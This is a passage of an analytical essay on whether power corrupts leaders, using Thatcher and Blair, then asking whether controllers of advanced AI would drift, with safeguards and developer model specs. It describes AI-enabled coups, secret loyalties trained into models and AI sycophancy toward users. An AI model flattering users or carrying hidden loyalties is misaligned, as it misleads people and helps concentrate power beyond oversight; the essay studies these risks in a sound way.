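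### Other reasons why a leader's language changes

War is an obvious alternative explanation for the rise in these markers. Marginal Revolution's *New markers of political and managerial hubris* (2013) quotes the journalist Gillian Tett as saying that they rose especially sharply after the Falklands war for Thatcher and after the Iraq war for Blair. Parliament expects a prime minister who has sent troops into battle to sound certain and to accept personal responsibility, so even a modest one might say "I am sure" more often.

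The timing of the change could help separate the explanations, but accounts of it differ. Medical Xpress reports that Blair's speech changed in the run-up to the invasion. If that is right, military success can't have caused the change, though overconfidence might have helped cause the war. If most of the change came after the invasion, Blair may have become more certain because he had to defend the decision every week. Entropy is open to a similar objection, since a prime minister will use a wider range of words when answering questions about a war, a budget and a scandal than in a quiet month.

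Illness can also change language. The University of Southampton's *Changing language in Harold Wilson's Commons speeches indicates cognitive deterioration* (2008) describes Peter Garrard's earlier analysis of another prime minister's vocabulary in his first, second and final terms. Garrard found changes in the final term and thought that early Alzheimer's disease may have contributed to Wilson's unexpected resignation in 1976. Using similar records, he attributed Wilson's changing language to cognitive decline and that of two other prime ministers to power. He may be right about all three, but word counts alone cannot establish the cause. Ageing and years of poor sleep could also change language, and both increase with time in office, as the effects of power should.

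Prepared speeches are difficult to study because a new speechwriter can suddenly change a leader's style. Garrard explained in The Psychologist that he chose Wilson's answers at Prime Minister's Questions because these sessions were mostly unscripted. However, prime ministers still bring briefing notes and rehearsed lines to them.

Changes in political style can affect comparisons between leaders. Since 1945, British prime ministers have become more willing to present policy as their personal decision, and the largest increase came under John Major, who was thought to be free of hubris.

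Scoring the same person in different offices would be more informative. Software can already estimate Big Five traits from speeches in the US Congress. If researchers applied it to someone's words as a backbencher, a minister, a prime minister and a former prime minister, a lasting change in personality should still show after the person left the premiership, while a style that came with the job should disappear. Subject matter could still distort the scores, because a foreign minister talks about enemies more than a transport minister does, and software may score this as suspicion. To separate the effects of personality from those of the office, researchers would need several leaders who had moved between the same offices, preferably in both directions.

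### Why long-serving leaders look worse

Even if nobody changed in office, long-serving leaders would have worse records than short-serving ones. Suppose every prime minister has a 10% chance each year of making a blunder that historians will call hubristic. Over eleven years, the chance of making at least one is 69%. The blunder is also likely to come near the end of a leader's time in office, because voters and colleagues often remove leaders who make one. The leader may then seem to have declined over many years, even though the risk was the same every year.

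In hindsight, people call a leader who ignored advice resolute if the war was won and out of touch with reality if it was lost. Owen's examples would be more persuasive if he had compared them with equally stubborn decisions that turned out well.

Selectorate theory gives some reason to expect that the most ruthless dictators last longest. If they do, long-serving dictators will look worse than newcomers. But differences in survival can't explain why a particular ruler behaves worse in year fifteen than in year two, because that requires a change in either the ruler or the situation.

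### Margaret Thatcher's eleven years

In Skidelsky's summary of Owen, Thatcher became overconfident after victory in the Falklands in 1982 and over the striking coal miners in 1985. She got rid of colleagues who disagreed with her, surrounded herself with "yes-men", and made the mistakes that led to her downfall in 1990. Her admirers would dispute parts of this account, but not that she was listening to fewer people by the end. The account concerns her judgement and her treatment of colleagues more than her morals.

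On the corruption account, success and deference changed Margaret Thatcher. There is some support for this in the fact that several ministers she fell out with, including her chancellor Nigel Lawson and her former foreign secretary Geoffrey Howe, had worked closely with her for years before they resigned. If she had always been impossible to work with, they would probably have left sooner.

But Thatcher had begun to remove dissenters before either victory. In September 1981, seven months before Argentina invaded the Falklands, she dismissed several ministers who opposed her economic policy. She had told her party the previous autumn that she was "not for turning". As education secretary in 1971, she had ended free school milk for children over seven despite public fury. On the selection account, these episodes are evidence that the Conservatives chose an unusually unyielding person. They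 may have chosen her partly for that reason, because she was willing to challenge Edward Heath for the leadership in 1975 when more senior colleagues were not.

On the amplification account, Thatcher's behaviour changed because she could get away with more. Her majority in parliament was 43 seats in 1979, so a couple of dozen rebels could defeat her, and a sensible prime minister had to negotiate even with colleagues she despised. In 1983 the majority rose to 144, and she could ignore them. The same stubbornness would lead to compromise in the first parliament and confrontation in the second. Flattery might have added to the effect, as ministers who wanted to keep their jobs learned not to bring her bad news.

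Thatcher's behaviour after she left office in 1990 does little to settle whether power caused her certainty. If Owen is right that hubris fades after leaders lose power, she should have mellowed. Instead, she attacked Major's policy on Europe from the House of Lords, which suggests that her certainty came from her personality rather than from holding office. But she had held strong views on Europe while in power, and someone can be certain without being hubristic.

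Cabinet papers could provide a fairer test than her reputation does. Historians could collect the written warnings she received from ministers or officials that a policy would fail, and ask readers who didn't know the date or the outcome to rate the strength of each warning. If she had become less open to argument, she would have given way less often in 1988 than in 1980 to warnings of equal strength. To rule out the effect of her majority, the historians would need to look separately at decisions that never required a vote in parliament.

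## Would well-meaning controllers of advanced AI change?

In November 1990, Margaret Thatcher's ministers told her one after another that she would lose a leadership ballot, and she resigned. Every ruler so far has depended on people who could withdraw their support. Some researchers worry that a future ruler could do without such people if AI systems did most of the work of officials, soldiers and engineers. Whoever controlled these systems, whether a head of government, a company boss or a small group, might start out wanting to cure diseases or prevent a war and still become tyrannical.

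The argument has four premises:

1. Control of advanced AI could give a few people great power with unusually few checks.
2. Such power would change their values or conduct for the worse.
3. Nobody would correct the change.
4. It would affect many people for a long time.

All four have to be true. If each had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 6%. That would make the outcome unlikely, but 6% is still a high risk for a disaster.

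### Fewer people who can refuse

Suppose a president orders the army to fire on a crowd, and ten officers have to pass the order on. If each has a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the order gets through only 11% of the time. If obedient AI systems replace nine of the officers, that rises to 80%. Developers could instead train the systems to refuse such orders. But thousands of copies of one model would probably all make the same decision, so a president who found a way around one copy's refusal could use it on the rest.

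*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways to seize power with advanced AI. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that governments and armies later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

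Checks on power could also weaken without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour, it can weaken both explicit controls on institutions, such as voting and consumer choice, and implicit ones. For example, a government that gets most of its taxes from automated firms has less to fear from a general strike.

In terms of selectorate theory, the winning coalition might shrink to the few people who hold the passwords. A ruler who needs nobody's support has no reason to pay off generals at the public's expense or to build clinics to please voters, so how such a ruler treated people would depend much more on character.

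Ordinary office also ends, because voters and parties remove leaders, and dictators fall ill and die. AI could help a ruler find plotters early and perhaps live longer through better medicine. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) also considers whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for running a copy of someone's mind on a computer, where it would not age.

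Nobody has this kind of power today. AI companies depend on investors, staff, chip suppliers and courts, and their customers can switch to a competitor. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared 102 language models from 17 companies. The first premise therefore requires one company or government to get far ahead of the others, or a few of them to agree to share control.

### Who would win a race for control?

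The people who control advanced AI may not be well-meaning to begin with. Davidson (2025), in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, argues that a person's taking over the world would itself be evidence that they have a dark personality. The formula for the invented town shows how strong that evidence might be. Suppose 5% of the people in a position to seize power have dark traits. If they are three times as likely as the others to try to seize it and succeed, there is a 14% chance that whoever did so has dark traits. If they are ten times as likely, the chance is 34%.

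No study has measured this ratio for coups. In ordinary careers it seems to be small, since disagreeable students had no more power than agreeable ones 14 years later. But workplaces reward people for being helpful, whereas a race for control might reward people for breaking promises and ignoring warnings. It could also favor people who rush, even if they aren't callous. If one company delays a system for a year of safety tests and its rival doesn't, the rival finishes first.

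Some people would join the race to control advanced AI because they feared that someone worse would win. Their fear might be justified, but their sincerity would not be reassuring if, as conjectured, people inherit a readiness to exploit power and don't know they have it. Selection would matter less if an elected government gained control lawfully, because voters and parliaments would have chosen the controllers for other reasons.

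Davidson also suggests that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because current models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people. But a chatbot's good manners, like a candidate's, are weak evidence of how it would behave with power. Davidson accepts that heavier training on economically useful work could make future models less nice.

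### Drift, hidden motives and changes of mind

Suppose a controller promises to hand over power after five years and then refuses. She may have planned this from the start, in which case she has not changed. She may have meant the promise but slowly come to feel that nobody else could do the job. This would be drift, a gradual change that she would have rejected at the start. Or she may have learned something that would change most people's minds, for instance that her successor intends to start a war.

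In each case, the public would see the same broken promise and probably hear the same explanation from her. Her early records might reveal a plan, because someone who never meant to leave would have started weakening courts and rivals in the first year. It is harder to tell whether she drifted or had a good reason to stay. Asking whether she would have accepted her present reasons five years ago may not settle it, because an AI persuasive enough to convince her now might have convinced her then too. A better test is whether people who gain nothing from the decision still accept her reasons after hearing a different adviser argue against those reasons.

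A controller's values could also go wrong without flattery or greed. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai points out that machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and sees no reason to expect human values to be different. Even an "aligned" AI, one that tries to do what people want, could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up. Someone who can suddenly redesign human emotions, for example, has no experience to draw on and may follow a bad argument that sounds wise. Dai's concern applies to kind and humble people as much as to narcissists, so screening for dark traits would not address it. However, nobody has tested this analogy between machine-learning systems and human values.

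A controller who never changed would also be dangerous. Many people in 1700 who were kind to their neighbours saw nothing wrong with slavery, and if one of them had held permanent power, they might have preserved it. Safeguards against drift should therefore not simply freeze a controller's first opinions.

Research on ordinary power gives the second premise mixed support. Promotion has no clear effect on dark traits, and the evidence for hubris syndrome comes from a few famous leaders. The Swiss money games are better evidence that power can worsen conduct, at least when nobody is watching. A controller of advanced AI would have far more power than anyone in these studies, so the results can't show whether the effect on that person would be large.

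### Flattery from machines

Powerful people have always had flatterers. Human flatterers get tired, contradict each other and sometimes resign, but an AI could flatter its controller all day. Researchers have begun to test how sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them too much, affects ordinary people.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

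The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. About half used a model that sided with users about as often as commercial ones do, and the rest used a model modified not to flatter. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than the other group did (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26), and their willingness to apologise or make amends was 0.49 points lower (0.22 to 0.75). In a 2025 version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A controller who relied on such a model might remain just as able to consider other people's perspectives but stop doing so because they no longer came up.

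Like many experiments on power, this one had no neutral group, so some of the difference may have come from the unflattering model making people humbler. Conlon and Schwardmann included people who got no advice, and their results are more reassuring. Their 1,500 participants each said which way they were leaning and then made ten of 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have been without the chatbot.

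When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more flattering, it brought people together less but still did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would push people apart. The researchers think that users learn something from the facts a chatbot provides and allow for its bias. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people somewhat more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

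### How a flatterer can mislead without lying

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) compares an adviser who draws examples from the world as it is with one who chooses examples that would be likely if the user's hypothesis were correct. The second adviser's examples may all be true, but the user never sees the ones that don't fit, so it matters a great deal whether users allow for this bias.

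Suppose a controller thinks there is a 50% chance that a new policy is popular, and asks an adviser for reports from the provinces. The adviser sends five favourable ones. If a favourable report is twice as likely when the policy is popular, and the controller believes the adviser picked the reports at random, the controller's estimate rises to about 97% (odds of 32 to 1). If the controller knows the adviser would have found five favourable reports whether or not the policy was popular, the reports are not evidence of its popularity, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

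In the paper's experiment, people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. For example, someone who guesses that the numbers rise by two learns little from seeing 10, 12, 14 if the true rule is that they rise by any amount. Among 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first and third rounds (*d* = 0.24). People who got random sequences saw numbers that fitted the rule but contradicted their guess. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a related mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief, because the AI endorses each bolder version of an idea in turn.

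Flattery may also affect how people see themselves. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models did not change participants' political attitudes, though models designed to flatter or challenge people sometimes did. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports the result closest to narcissism, but thinking oneself better than average during an experiment is a temporary state, not a trait.

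The longest of these studies lasted three weeks. In five studies with 3,075 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*). If a controller came to find human advisers tiresome in the same way, they might consult fewer of them. However, we can infer little about thirty years in power from three weeks of ordinary use.

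Unlike all of these participants, a controller could choose how much the AI flatters. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted a model that flattered them as much as commercial chatbots do more than one that didn't flatter at all. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found a model less useful and less enjoyable when it flattered them even more than usual. So most people seem to want roughly as much flattery as chatbots already provide. At that level, the models side with half of the people whom a forum judged to be in the wrong.

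An AI could become a flatterer without its controller asking for one. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers train models on users' feedback, so people who rate pleasing answers higher will get more of them. An AI trained on one ruler's ratings could learn that ruler's particular vanities.

### Could secure power make people kinder?

There is a serious case for optimism. Many rulers were cruel because they needed forced labour, were short of money or feared that a rival would kill them. A controller whose machines did all the work, and whom nobody could overthrow, would have none of these reasons. The controller could also be generous and remain very rich. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the controller could keep 90% of what it produced and still share ten times the world's current output among everyone else.

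The experiments on insecure leaders fit this view, since some people treated others worse when they felt incompetent or could lose their position. If fear causes much of the harm that powerful people do, removing the fear should reduce that harm.

But the student leaders in the Swiss money games had nothing to fear from their followers, and many still broke their own rule. The owner of a vast automated economy may not want money the way students do, but people also want admiration, obedience and the triumph of their religion or ideology, and wealth doesn't satisfy those desires. Such an owner would find it as easy to dominate people as to be generous to them.

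The optimistic case also applies only to someone without rivals. Two controllers who each feared an attack would have the same reasons past rulers had to spy, conscript and suppress dissent. Even a controller who eventually became secure would first have to go through a dangerous period, and might acquire lasting habits of suspicion.

Honest AI advice could also prevent the harm that rulers cause because people lie to them. In 1959 the Communist Party chief of Ryazan, a region near Moscow, promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple its meat deliveries in a year. Local officials met the target by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and by buying animals from other regions. The next year production collapsed, and the party chief killed himself. An AI with access to the farm records and no career to protect could have warned Khrushchev before the cows were slaughtered.

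Honest advice from AI is probably the best argument against the third premise, that nobody would correct the change. Such advice can correct mistakes of fact when the controller wants the truth. A controller who has drifted may want something else, and AI that accurately explains how to suppress a protest makes the drift more harmful. Honest advice would help most if the controller arranged early on for the AI to volunteer criticism and also let other people see its warnings.

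### A 1% yearly risk

A small chance of drift can add up over a long time. If a controller has a probability *p* of serious drift each year, the chance that it happens within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, an invented number not based on any study, this is about 8% over eight years and 26% over thirty. The true value of *p* could be ten times higher or close to zero. It might also rise over time as flatterers replace critics, or fall as the controller becomes more secure.

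The result also depends on how the risk is distributed. The 26% assumes that everyone has the same 1% chance each year, as a simple version of the corruption account would suggest. Suppose instead that 5% of people have a 20% chance each year and the rest have none, which is closer to the amplification account. The average risk in the first year is still 1%, but the chance over thirty years is only 5%, because the people at risk mostly drift early and no one else does. Watching new controllers closely for their first ten years would catch most cases under the second assumption, but only about a third under the first.

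Correction also makes a large difference. Suppose everyone has the 1% yearly risk of drifting, but each year critics have a 20% chance of returning a drifted controller to their earlier values. The chance that the controller is in a drifted state in year thirty then falls from 26% to just under 5%. The third premise therefore matters as much as the second. A democracy can survive leaders who drift because it keeps replacing or restraining them.

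The fourth premise is about how much harm is done before this happens. A shop supervisor who drifts may make a dozen people miserable until they find other jobs. Althaus and Baumann argue that malevolent people with advanced technology could cause human extinction or suffering on an enormous scale. A well-meaning controller who drifted slightly would be much less dangerous than a sadist, but small faults could still do great harm if nobody could escape them. A controller who had merely become impatient with criticism might have AI systems delete it everywhere.

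### Safeguards

The best safeguard depends on which account of power is right.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Selection: people with dark traits gain control | Misses people who change later |
| Shared control | Corruption: one person drifts | Partners may drift together |
| Term limits | Corruption: drift grows or lasts with long tenure | A controller may refuse to leave |
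| Outside audits | Corruption and amplification: nobody sees misconduct | Someone must be able to act on the findings |

Althaus and Baumann propose developing measures of malevolence that people can't manipulate, and using them for screening. If 50 of 1,000 candidates have dark traits, and a test rejects 80% of them and 10% of everyone else, only 10 of the 865 who pass, or 1.2%, have dark traits. If candidates learn to fake their answers, so that the test catches only 20% of those with dark traits, the share is 4.5%, hardly better than the 5% without a test. Current questionnaires would be easy to fake when so much was at stake. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, rates work on the problem "sometimes recommended" because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priorities.

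If everyone had the same 1% yearly risk of drifting, screening would not help, but requiring several people to agree could. Suppose five people control the AI and any three can give it orders. If each has a 26% chance of drifting within thirty years, independently of the others, the chance that at least three drift is about 11%. If four must agree, the chance that at least four drift is about 2%. But five people who work together, fear the same enemies and consult the same flattering model will not drift independently. Shared control would be safer if they had different advisers and jobs that kept them in touch with different people.

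Term limits reduce the expected time under a controller who has drifted. If four people serve eight years each instead of one serving for 32, that time falls from 4.8 years to 1.4, because successors start afresh. The chance that at least one controller drifts is about 28% either way. If those who drift also refuse to leave, the limit achieves nothing, so someone else has to be able to cut off their access to the AI. Each handover also gives people with dark traits another chance to get in. If 5% of new controllers have them, the chance that at least one of four does is 19%, and one may be enough to end the rotation. Term limits therefore work best combined with screening.

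Auditors could look for secret loyalties in the AI, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, and keep records of the orders that controllers give. They could also test for flattery by sending identical questions from the controller's account and an anonymous one, then publishing any difference in the answers. Conlon and Schwardmann used a similar method to compare models, sending each one the same 60 opening messages. If the AI rated a plan as reckless when a stranger proposed it but bold when the controller did, other people would know not to trust the controller's confidence.

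### What developers have promised

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, Anthropic treats an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group, including its own staff, as one of the worst outcomes. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, notes that under the constitution Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. If the training worked, such refusals would restore some of the check on power that is lost when AI replaces people who could refuse.

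The same article objects that Anthropic has models for specialised uses that don't fully fit the constitution. It concludes that the rule does not cover the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. This would be a large gap, since refusing an illegitimate order would matter most in a military.

OpenAI has taken a somewhat different approach. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it opposes AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports a similar position in principles published by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But OpenAI also wants its models to follow a chain of command (its published rules, then instructions from the company, developers and users) and not to pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October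 2026) keeps this emphasis by making faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within boundaries that the company sets.

An obedient model is less likely to act on mistaken values of its own, but it offers less protection if the people in charge become corrupt. A model that refuses illegitimate orders could stop corrupt leaders, but it could also wrongly refuse a lawful government, and people would then find the model harder to correct.

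Both companies write the rules for their own models. A critic in Lawfare argues that a real constitution protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and that Anthropic's document does not set out to do this. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, but points out that it doesn't say who has to approve changes. If the people who command a model can also rewrite its rules, a rule against helping them seize power will protect the public only as long as they choose to keep it.
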